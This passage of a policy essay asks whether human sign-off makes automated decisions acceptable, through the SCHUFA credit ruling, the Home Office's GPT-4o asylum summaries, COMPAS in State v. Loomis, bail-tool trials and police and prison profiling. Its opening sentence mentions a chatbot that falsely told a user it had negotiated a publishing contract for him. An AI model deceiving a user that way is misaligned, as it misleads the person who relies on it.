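Ji's main examples are people who use AI to plan their own lives, such as a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot told him it had negotiated a publishing contract for his poems. Nobody has deceived a refused borrower in that way. But Ji also points out that someone who fails to appeal can appear to have made a meaningful choice, and a bank or a ministry can easily mistake silence for acceptance. Ji's argument is philosophical and does not measure how often this happens. Requiring that people be able to reshape decisions also goes too far in some settings. A bank doesn't wrong an applicant by refusing to let her rewrite its lending rules, provided she can correct the facts it relies on or borrow from somebody else.

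### Who decided in the SCHUFA case

Credit is an intermediate case because a refused borrower can often try another lender, but that lender may consult the same credit agency.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about a woman called OQ in the court papers. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but cited trade secrecy to withhold which facts it had counted and how heavily. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

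Nobody could explain the refusal to OQ. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision. The lender had made the decision, but lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When the article applies, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* that a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse the loan. Companies had generally assumed that having a human at the last step exempted them from Article 22.

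The court went through the article's three conditions in turn. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The court read the word broadly enough to cover calculating a credit score, because the regulation is concerned with any act that significantly affects someone. On the second condition, the court looked at SCHUFA's process for producing the score, which was automated. What the bank's employee did afterwards was irrelevant to that condition.

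The third condition depended on how the bank used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Since the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score significantly affects the applicant. The EU Court of Justice concluded that, in these circumstances, a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates the score.

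The court supported this reading by appealing to the law's purpose. If calculating the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank would not have one to give.

Under the ruling, the GDPR prohibits this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The court left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, though the German court seriously doubted that it did.

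The reasoning holds even if the bank's employee was careful. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its employee may have read all 100 files and sincerely agreed with the score 98 times, and the refusals may even be correct. But the score still determines the outcome for nearly everyone below the threshold, so those people need to know how the agency calculated it.

In its ruling, the court gave no figure for "strongly", so a bank that lends to one in five low-scoring applicants could argue that its staff really decide. A refused applicant can hardly test that argument, because the bank holds the lending data.

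The rights that follow from the ruling also differ in value. Human intervention may just mean that another employee of the same company looks at the score. Information gives the applicant more power if it is specific. She can do nothing with the answer that her score reflects her "payment history", but if the agency tells her that an unpaid phone bill of €80 lowered the score, she can send the receipt if she has paid it. Ji describes research on "recourse", the changes a person would have to make to get a different result. For a borrower whose record is accurate, that might mean paying off a particular debt and applying again.

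Contesting a score can take a long time. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. A person who needs a loan to replace a broken boiler can't wait that long. But the court held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which companies must obey even if nobody invokes it, so it helps people who would never bring a case themselves.

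### When a borrower can try another bank

Competition can protect borrowers better than human sign-off if lenders judge them on different information. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to three banks, and each bank's scoring wrongly refuses one in ten of them. The table shows how many people all three banks would refuse.

| How the banks decide | Creditworthy people refused by all three |
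|---|---|
| Same score, no review | 1,000 |
| Same score, and each bank's reviewer catches 30% of wrong refusals | 343 |
| Different scores, no review | 10 |
| Different scores, and each bank's reviewer catches 30% of wrong refusals | 3 |

When all three banks use the same score, they refuse the same 1,000 people. When their scores make unrelated mistakes, all three wrongly refuse only 10 people in 10,000, and review gets seven of them a loan. In practice, competition helps less than this because different lenders' data overlap, and so do their mistakes. Review may also help less. If reviewers at all three banks read the same credit report and overlook the same errors, 700 people remain without a loan in the second row instead of 343.

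Competition also means that a wrongful refusal costs the bank a little money. Suppose a bank earns €600 from a €10,000 loan that the borrower repays, and loses €6,000 if she defaults. It will refuse a group of applicants if one in ten is likely to default, because for every ten loans it would earn €5,400 and lose €6,000. Nine out of ten of them would have repaid. The refusals are correct by the bank's own standards, so an employee who reviewed them would have no reason to overturn them. A competitor with better information about those nine could profit from lending to them.

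Human discretion in lending can also introduce discrimination, since loan officers have preferences of their own, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. Suppose a loan officer may make exceptions for applicants whose scores are too low, and he approves 100 of 1,000 from the majority population but 40 of 1,000 from a minority. He may have a decent reason for each exception, such as a convincing explanation for a missed payment. But if the two groups are equally likely to repay, he has favoured the majority, whereas he would have refused all 2,000 if he had followed the score alone.

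Scores can discriminate too, as the GDPR warns. A bank can test a score on thousands of past applications before using it, but it can find a pattern in an officer's exceptions only after he has made many of them. This is a reason to record and compare exceptions, but not to forbid them, because the 140 people the officer approved may all have deserved their loans.

An ordinary refusal of credit can therefore be acceptable even if nobody at the bank has signed it, provided the applicant has other lenders who use different information, an explanation specific enough to dispute, and an outside body that can make the bank or the credit agency correct its records. A signature adds little to these protections and can't replace them. If an applicant's credit file wrongly records a bankruptcy, she may meet the same error at every bank in town. The credit agency is then in effect the only decider,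 and she needs it to correct the file much more than she needs another bank employee to look at it.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

An asylum seeker in Britain can't take her claim to another ministry if the Home Office, the interior ministry, wrongly refuses her. The government may then send her back to the people she fled, and the ministry may never learn what happened to her.

Since April 2026, Home Office caseworkers have used a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. From July 2025, the ministry gave all asylum caseworkers a second tool, which finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

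In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in April, the minister Alex Norris said that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that the arrival of AI had not changed this. The policy may have mattered less when the only tools were filing systems, but it now hides an AI summary of what the claimant said. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that claimants can correct the record of their interview but are not allowed to see the summary.

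Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that the police came looking for her in March and again in June, and that she fled in July. The summary mentions only the visit in March. A caseworker who relies on it may wonder why she stayed for four months after the police came, and doubt her whole account. If she had seen the summary, she could have quickly pointed out the missing visit.

In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson gave the ministry's standard reply, that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". This matters for accuracy, because a caseworker who knows the file could notice what the summary left out. But even if the reply is entirely true, it doesn't change the answer to any of the four questions about power.

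### What the pilot left untested

The Home Office tried both tools in 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In the trial of the summary tool, one group of caseworkers used it for 334 cases and a comparison group handled 95 cases without it. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average. The ministry checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found them similar in quality. None of the 11 caseworkers it interviewed after the second phase of the trial thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

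But technical specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The trial therefore showed that summaries which had passed a check did no obvious harm, but it could not show whether caseworkers would notice a bad one.

The caseworkers' impressions don't fill this gap, because people can misjudge how far they have followed advice, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment found. Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey whose results the ministry used, and six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. This made it harder to check a statement against what the claimant had said, and some caseworkers reported saving little time as a result.

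The ministry was open about much of this. It called the pilots small, noted that it hadn't chosen the two offices to be representative, and recommended fixing the tools' limitations and monitoring the tools closely after any wider rollout.

A week before the summary tool went into operation, the minister was still citing the pilot's 9 per cent as its error rate, in another answer titled *Asylum* (2026). Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report on the October investigation, gives worse results from later checks. Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries, about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases, and 45 (22 per cent) failed at the first stage. At a second stage they examined 56, and 30 failed.

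It is unclear how the experts defined a failure or how the two stages fit together. If the second stage was a closer look at doubtful summaries and replaced the first verdict, 15 per cent of the sample was unfit for use. If the 30 failures were all additional to the first 45, the share was 37 per cent. The experts may also have been stricter than the specialists in the pilot, so the model may not have got worse. But if the sample was typical, even 15 per cent would mean unfit summaries for 10,500 of the 70,000 people. In the pilot, somebody would have removed those summaries before a caseworker saw them. With 0.3 per cent of summaries now checked, caseworkers would have to find almost all of these errors themselves.

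The search tool is checked even less. In April, a minister told Parliament in a third answer titled *Asylum* (2026) that experts were still testing it. By August, according to Electronic Immigration Network, another minister had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### Whether the caseworkers read the transcript

A bad summary needn't lead to a bad decision. The Home Office requires caseworkers to read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and its quality checks cover whether they considered every document. A caseworker who reads the transcript carefully should notice that the police came twice.

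This is hard to reconcile fully with the time saved. Part of the saving could be harmless. A caseworker may read the full transcript and use the summary weeks later to remind herself of the case, as some in the pilot said they did. She may also read faster because she already knows the outline, or she may skim the pages that the summary seems to cover. The pilot's time records don't distinguish between these possibilities, but the difference matters because the more of the saving comes from reading less, the less protection the caseworker's approval provides.

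The ministry has good reasons to want faster decisions. People with good claims suffer while they wait, and a caseworker tired from reading long transcripts can miss the second police visit even when no language model is involved. So far, no public evidence shows that the tools have shortened the wait. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Staffing or policy might explain both changes, so these figures don't show that the tools slowed decisions.

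Caseworkers also made many mistakes without summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *UNHCR publishes detailed observations raising concerns over the Immigration and Asylum Bill* reports a finding by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, that between 36 and 40 per cent of refusals or revocations of protection were overturned on appeal in every quarter from April 2025 to March 2026, when the summary tool was not yet in general use. Some appeals may have succeeded because of new evidence, but UNHCR's audit of asylum interviews found that officials sometimes decide on too little information. A good summary might well help with that. Still, the ministry's reply relies on the judgment of trained caseworkers as the safeguard against the tool's mistakes, and the appeal figures cast some doubt on that judgment.

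### Who can make the ministry answer

For now, asylum seekers do have a strong answer to the third question, because they can appeal to an independent tribunal. A refused claimant doesn't always need to know about the summary to win. If the refusal letter says she waited four months after the only police visit, she can show the tribunal the transcript page that mentions a second visit. The tribunal can then correct the decision without anyone discovering why the caseworker got it wrong.

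This works less well if the letter says only that her account is implausible, and it doesn't reveal patterns of error. Suppose the model tends to leave out events that a claimant mentions late in a long interview. Fifty people might win their appeals for reasons that seem unrelated, while the model keeps omitting such events from other claimants' cases.

The government also plans to replace the tribunal for most of these cases. Its Immigration and Asylum Bill, which left the House of Commons in November 2026, would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The International Bar Association's *Immigration* describes this as an independent body within the Home Office. Adjudicators would replace judges in hearing appeals, and many would not need a legal qualification. UNHCR supports the aim of clearing the backlog and welcomes the further right of appeal to a higher tribunal on points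 of law. But it warns that much about the new body remains undecided, including when it could determine an appeal without an oral hearing. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) list a clause on speeding up cases at the request of the Secretary of State, who is a party to them. The new body's members may be fully independent, but claimants would have less reason to be sure of that than they have now.

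Most of the pressure on the ministry has come from other people. The Open Rights Group got its information from six freedom of information responses and from ministers' replies to two members of Parliament, who tabled eleven questions, but the ministry refused to release the instructions it gives the model. The group had earlier commissioned a *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) from three barristers, who concluded that the ministry's use of the tools was likely to be unlawful. The barristers were working for a campaigning organisation and no court has endorsed their view, but according to Electronic Immigration Network it could help claimants challenge decisions in which caseworkers used the tools. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year, though he hasn't confirmed that he will inspect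 the tools.

The Open Rights Group wants the ministry to suspend both tools. A smaller change would be to show each claimant her summary before the decision and let her correct it, as she can already correct the record of the interview. She knows better than any caseworker how many times the police came. She might need an interpreter and a few days, which would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save. She would find it harder to correct a summary of conditions in her country, and a claimant too frightened or ill to reply would need help. But a caseworker who had her corrections would at least have evidence the model lacked.

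## Predictions about individuals in bail, sentencing and policing

A defendant in a criminal court has protections that an asylum seeker at the Home Office lacks. She hears the case against her in public, usually with a lawyer, and can appeal to a higher court. The judge doesn't work for the prosecution and can ignore a computer's advice without asking a supervisor. So if human sign-off can make automated outputs acceptable anywhere, it should do so in a criminal court.

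Many American judges must win elections, and a judge who releases a man who then commits a murder may lose her seat. Nobody can identify the people she jailed who would have stayed out of trouble. She therefore takes a bigger personal risk when she overrules a high risk score than when she overrules a low one.

### What a risk score means

American courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. COMPAS, one of the best-known tools, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of reoffending from one to ten. The rating describes people like him. If police rearrested 60 of the last 100 people with his score, the
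score can't show whether he will be like the 60 who were rearrested or the 40 who weren't, because all 100 were rated the same.

Which people count as similar to a defendant depends on the facts that the designers chose to record. Wisconsin's corrections department, quoted in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), warns that some young, unemployed people who were first arrested early in life and have failed under supervision before will get a medium or high score for risk of violence, even though they have never been violent.

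The label "high risk" can also overstate the risk. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 released defendants will commit a violent crime, and that a tool flags 200 of the 1,000, including 30 of those 50. The flagged defendants are three times as likely as average to commit a violent crime, so the flag is informative, but 170 of the 200 will not commit one. The tool classifies 810 people correctly, while a useless tool that flagged nobody would classify 950 correctly.

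Researchers therefore often measure how well a tool ranks people. They pair people who reoffended with people who didn't, and calculate how often the one who reoffended had the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American bail tools. At 0.7, a tool ranks seven in ten pairs correctly.

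Most of these studies count arrests or convictions, because nobody can count the crimes that police never hear about. Suppose 40 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods offend again, but police catch 10 of the 40 in one and 20 in the other. A tool that learns from arrests will rate people from the second neighbourhood as twice as risky. A judge who checked its predictions against later arrests would find them accurate.

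A judge can check the facts behind a score, such as the number of previous arrests, but not the forecast, because the outcome isn't known yet. She may have information the tool didn't use, such as that the defendant has just found a job, and her own estimate may be better for it. But if a man with a 60 per cent score goes on to behave well, that doesn't show that the score was wrong, so she learns little from experience about which scores to distrust.

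### The challenge in *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing put him at high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

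The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and his risk assessments. The judge also treated the shooting as an aggravating factor, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the judge had violated his right to due process by using the scores. He couldn't test their accuracy, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its method secret. He also objected that the judge had sentenced him based on a group's behaviour, and that the scores took his sex into account.

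In July 2016 the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the sentence. It held that Loomis could check the recorded answers about his past, including a count of 12 arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. It also found that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that he had not proved the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

The court took the objection about groups more seriously. It accepted that letting the score determine a sentence might violate due process. But it reasoned that a score used as one factor among several gave the judge more information to fit the sentence to the person. The court expected judges to use their discretion when a score didn't suit the defendant, as corrections staff already did. The corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases.

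The court therefore allowed judges to consider a score but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score must not determine whether an offender can live safely in the community either, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe keeps secret how the tool weighs its factors.
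- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

### Whether the judge's discretion was enough

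Under these limits, a score seems to add nothing, as Green objected, because other reasons must support the sentence without it. One answer is that a score may confirm what the judge already thinks, but this is useful only if the opposite result would have made her reconsider.

The Loomis court lists diverting low-risk offenders from prison among the proper uses of COMPAS, but it also forbids judges to use scores to decide who goes to prison. The two rules are compatible if a score can only help the defendant, by keeping him out of prison when it is low. The court did not put it this way, and the sentencing judge had cited Loomis's high score as a reason against probation.

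The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may well have been right. The shooting and Loomis's record were weighty reasons for the sentence, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it if the judge had not mentioned the scores. But people are bad at judging how much they rely on advice, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment found.

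The warnings may not help much either. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders doesn't learn by how much, or whether it has done so for the defendant in front of her. She may pass on a bias if she ignores the warning, but any correction she makes to the score is a guess. In Loomis's case, the judge had seen the department's advice about sentencing but not the full list of warnings, which the court drew up afterwards.

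Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, a distinction that is hard to apply when sentencing someone. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court had not understood COMPAS. It had refused a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Trial judges, who have less time, now had to decide how much weight to give its scores.

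The court's reasoning protects a defendant who notices a mistake in his file, or whose judge has good evidence that he differs from his group. It does little for a defendant whose file is correct and whose score is high, because his judge cannot find out whether he is one of the 60 or one of the 40.

### What judges in Kentucky and Virginia did with scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. This matters because judges' discretion would protect nobody if they simply obeyed the scores.

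Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory for bail in 2011 to jail fewer people, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results because, she writes in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, there was almost no evidence about what such tools do in practice. She found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, The Intercept (2020) reports. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

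Stevenson attributed the fall to judges going back to their old ways. Criminal Legal News adds that changes in the law had given them more leeway to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how they used it. Stevenson's study compares release rates before and after the reform, so it shows the rise and fall more clearly than the reasons for them.

Judges also overrode the tool unevenly. Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study of defendants the tool rated as moderate risks. The magazine credits the study to Stevenson, but it appears to be by the economist Alex Albright. Judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a defendant if the defendant was Black, and they tended to treat "moderate" as low for white defendants and as high for Black ones. Some of the gap may reflect facts about the cases that the score left out, but we would expect this pattern from selective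 adherence.

Uneven overrides can introduce a bias that the tool itself lacks, just as a loan officer's exceptions to a credit score can. An auditor who tested only the tool before a court adopted it would miss this bias.

Virginia adopted risk assessment statewide in 2002, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to the working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the changes roughly cancelled out. Stevenson (2021) reports no net fall in imprisonment, although the state had explicitly told judges that this was the purpose. The published version of the working paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable gain in public safety either. The scores also mattered less over time.

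Judges in Virginia departed systematically from the tool's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an offender's age, marital status and job were all associated with more lenient treatment than the tool advised, while Black offenders got longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac think judges may have had aims other than preventing crime. Youth, for example, raises many risk scores but also makes some judges think an offender is less to blame. A judge who is more lenient with a 19-year-old for this reason has read his score correctly but decided that his lesser blame matters more, as sentencing law allows her to. This reasoning doesn't justify treating Black offenders more harshly.

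### The Dane County trial

Studies like these can't fully separate the effect of a score from everything else that changed at the same time. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, isolated that effect by giving the judge a bail tool's assessment only in a random half of cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and nine facts about his criminal history. It leads to a recommendation either to release him on his signature or to require cash bail. Some defendants pay the bail and go free, so a recommendation of cash bail does not always lead to jail.

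The table draws on the 1,891 cases counted by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
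| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The first column shows why a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence. The judge's decisions matched 70 per cent of the recommendations she never saw, and showing her the recommendations raised that rate by only about six percentage points. It also changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, with hardly any effect on the total number.

The researchers could not directly observe whether the changes were improvements, because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. Random assignment helps solve this problem because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released.

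Imagine 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the tool, the judge releases 750 on their signature, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 commit new crimes. With it, she also releases 750, but 620 stay out of trouble and 130 commit new crimes. We don't know how many people who would have stayed out of trouble had to pay cash bail in either group, but there must be 20 fewer in the second. The tool has also led the judge to require cash bail from 20 more people who would have committed new crimes, so it has prevented 40 mistakes in total.

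The real trial showed no clear improvement of this kind. In the published analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants separately. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

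If the tool had decided alone, it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people than the judge did. Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with releasing someone who commits a new crime. If it is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better. Neither was clearly better at any of the lower weightings that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

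These are interim data from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, but the trial is probably the best evidence available on what happens when a judge has a score and is free to reject it. She rejected about a quarter of the recommendations she saw, more often to be lenient than to be harsh, so she was not rubber-stamping them. Her review protected some defendants from recommendations that were too severe. But she made equally good decisions without the tool, so those defendants would have been just as well protected if the county had never adopted it.

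### The case for following the score

Defenders of scores can reply that judges are a poor standard of comparison. Bail hearings are often short, and judges who say they weigh many factors may use very few. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants. Judges also differ in how strict they are, so a defendant's freedom may depend on which judge hears the case.

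The best-known evidence comes from New York City, where Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past bail cases. They found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed more people but didn't concentrate on the riskiest. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (here, mostly failing to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

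The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions. Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. An algorithm that replaced judges only where they made such mistakes would have done better than the judges alone. The benefit of replacing them in every case was less certain and depended on how one weighed the different kinds of error.

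This is a serious argument for using scores, but it makes sign-off harder to defend as a safeguard. The simulated gains assume that judges follow the algorithm. When real judges could choose whether to follow it, as in Kentucky and Virginia, much of the benefit disappeared or never occurred. To get the full gain, a court has to discourage overrides, and the more it does so, the less the judge's approval protects a defendant whom the algorithm has misjudged.

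Risk scores can be more or less punitive than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation in which strictly following Virginia's recommendations would have meant shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. In Dane County, the tool was harsher than the judge, but how harsh it was depended on where officials chose to draw the line between release and cash bail. A pooled analysis of 22 studies found less imprisonment where courts used risk tools. For a court that imprisoned half of its defendants, the estimate would mean a fall to about 39 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

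Discretion might work better if judges overrode scores only because of facts the tool had not counted. In research summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or had aggravating circumstances in their case reports. Judges who did worse than the algorithm also used information outside the score, but it was less useful. They were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict misbehaviour. The sample is small, but a court could copy the method by recording the reason for each override and later telling judges which reasons had predicted misbehaviour.

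### Police officers and face-recognition matches

Police officers use automated outputs with fewer safeguards. They often decide within hours, with no defence lawyer present, and they work for the organisation that is trying to solve the crime.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. A face-recognition search had matched a poor image from the shop's camera with his old driving-licence photograph. An investigator then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Officers were supposed to treat the match as a lead and look for other evidence, which the contractor's choice seemed to provide.

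The choice was very weak evidence, because the search had already selected Williams for looking like the thief. A search program that compared a picture with ten million photographs and wrongly matched one innocent person in a million would produce ten innocent people who resemble the suspect. If police put any of them among five strangers, a witness who remembered the suspect's face would probably pick that person, because of the same resemblance that caused the program's false match.

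Better evidence would have come from something other than his face, such as where his phone was that day. Police can check a face match against such evidence, unlike a forecast that someone will reoffend. Williams either was in the shop or wasn't, and an officer could have found out before arresting him. The failure was in police practice, as Detroit's police accepted in a 2024 settlement when they agreed not to arrest people on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

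With VioGén, a tool used by Spanish police, the main danger is a risk level that is too low rather than too high. The interior ministry introduced it in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a partner or former partner who has reported him. An officer answers a set of questions, and the system proposes a risk level, which officers can raise. The level determines how much protection the woman gets. One that is too low may leave her without protection, and an officer who double-checks only high levels will miss it. The woman can often supply what the questionnaire missed, for instance that he has started waiting outside her office, but only if the officer asks and she feels safe enough to answer.

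In Catalonia, prison staff can similarly change the ratings produced by RisCanvi, which estimates, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to commit another violent crime. If a report on early release cites the rating, the staff and the judge may each assume that the other checks it, and both may then approve a rating that neither has examined.

### Profiling prisoners in England and Wales

Prisons in England and Wales also rely on scores that staff can override. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), a parliamentary report, lists the profiling of prisoners among the current uses of AI that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The charity Prison Reform Trust (2025) described the tools in evidence to the committee's inquiry.

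One of them, the Digital Categorisation Service, recommends a security category for each new prisoner, and a member of staff confirms or overrides it. The category affects where the prisoner lives and how soon he can move to less strict conditions. Another tool estimates how many violent incidents he is likely to be involved in over the next year, using his age, his record of violence and his time in custody. It supports about 50,000 decisions a year on a prisoner's first category and 83,000 on changing it.

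Ethnic minority and Muslim men are over-represented in prison, and more so in the higher security categories. The prison service's own assessment found a small increase in this disparity during the pilot of the categorisation tool, but concluded that the tool did not appear to have caused it. The Prison Reform Trust suspects that the cause is intelligence reports about these men, which may reflect bias and which the men can't effectively challenge. This suggests that an officer who checks the tool's recommendation against the intelligence file may be relying on the same reports that caused the disparity.

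Ordinary mistakes are also hard to remove. The Offender Assessment System, or OASys, combines several scores with the judgment of prison and probation staff, and Statewatch reports that it profiles more than 1,300 people a day. According to the Prison Reform Trust, staff copy inaccurate information from one OASys report into the next, and prisoners struggle to get it taken out. If a report wrongly records that a man assaulted an officer, the same assault may appear in five reports after five years. A conscientious reviewer who compares them will find that they agree, and may trust the claim more than if she had read only one.

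A defendant like Loomis could at least check the answers about his past in front of a judge who had the same document. The Trust wants something similar for prisoners, including an independent arbiter who could order a prison to delete false information and review the decision. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee recommended a new law with a ban on inappropriate profiling. The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International, the deadline has passed and ministers have made no commitments.

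## Decisions that no reviewer could justify

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a ban on inappropriate profiling, which goes further than asking prison staff to check it more carefully. A ban makes most sense where the fourth premise of the argument for sign-off is false, because the rule, data or purpose could not support even a correct decision. Careful checking would not help there, since the decision would be unacceptable even if the reviewer did her job perfectly.

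### The ideal reviewer

An ideal reviewer would have unlimited time for each file, access to any evidence that exists today, no prejudices and no fear of her manager. She could approve or reject each output, but she would have to apply the agency's rule. If she could replace the rule with a better one, she would be making policy, and we could learn nothing about the system from her approval.

The ideal reviewer would correct many mistakes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe a computerised assessment of whether ill people should get a state-funded carer. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The ideal reviewer would notice this at once. She would also find the missing payslip and read all 50 pages of the asylum interview.

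Some decisions would pass a reviewer's checks and still be unacceptable. If the rule is to suspend claimants born in a certain country, a reviewer can confirm where they were born, but that doesn't justify suspending them. In the Robodebt scheme, a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct, even though the averaging rule was unlawful.

A rule can also be consistent and lawful but silly. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Suppose the only shop in town sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with big feet are faster. Shoe colour then predicts speed quite well. The reviewer could confirm that a girl's shoes are red, but a fast girl with small feet could fairly ask why the coach didn't time her instead.

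Forecasts are harder to classify. The ideal reviewer knows everything about a defendant's past and present, so she may be able to improve on his risk score. But some people commit crimes on impulse, and no document that exists today could show her who will. People disagree about whether an authority may lock someone up based on a forecast that even she can't check, and the answer depends partly on what is wrong with deciding by prediction.

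### Deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then basing a decision about that individual on the prediction. The term covers COMPAS and Allegheny County's child welfare tool, but not software that applies welfare rules written by officials.

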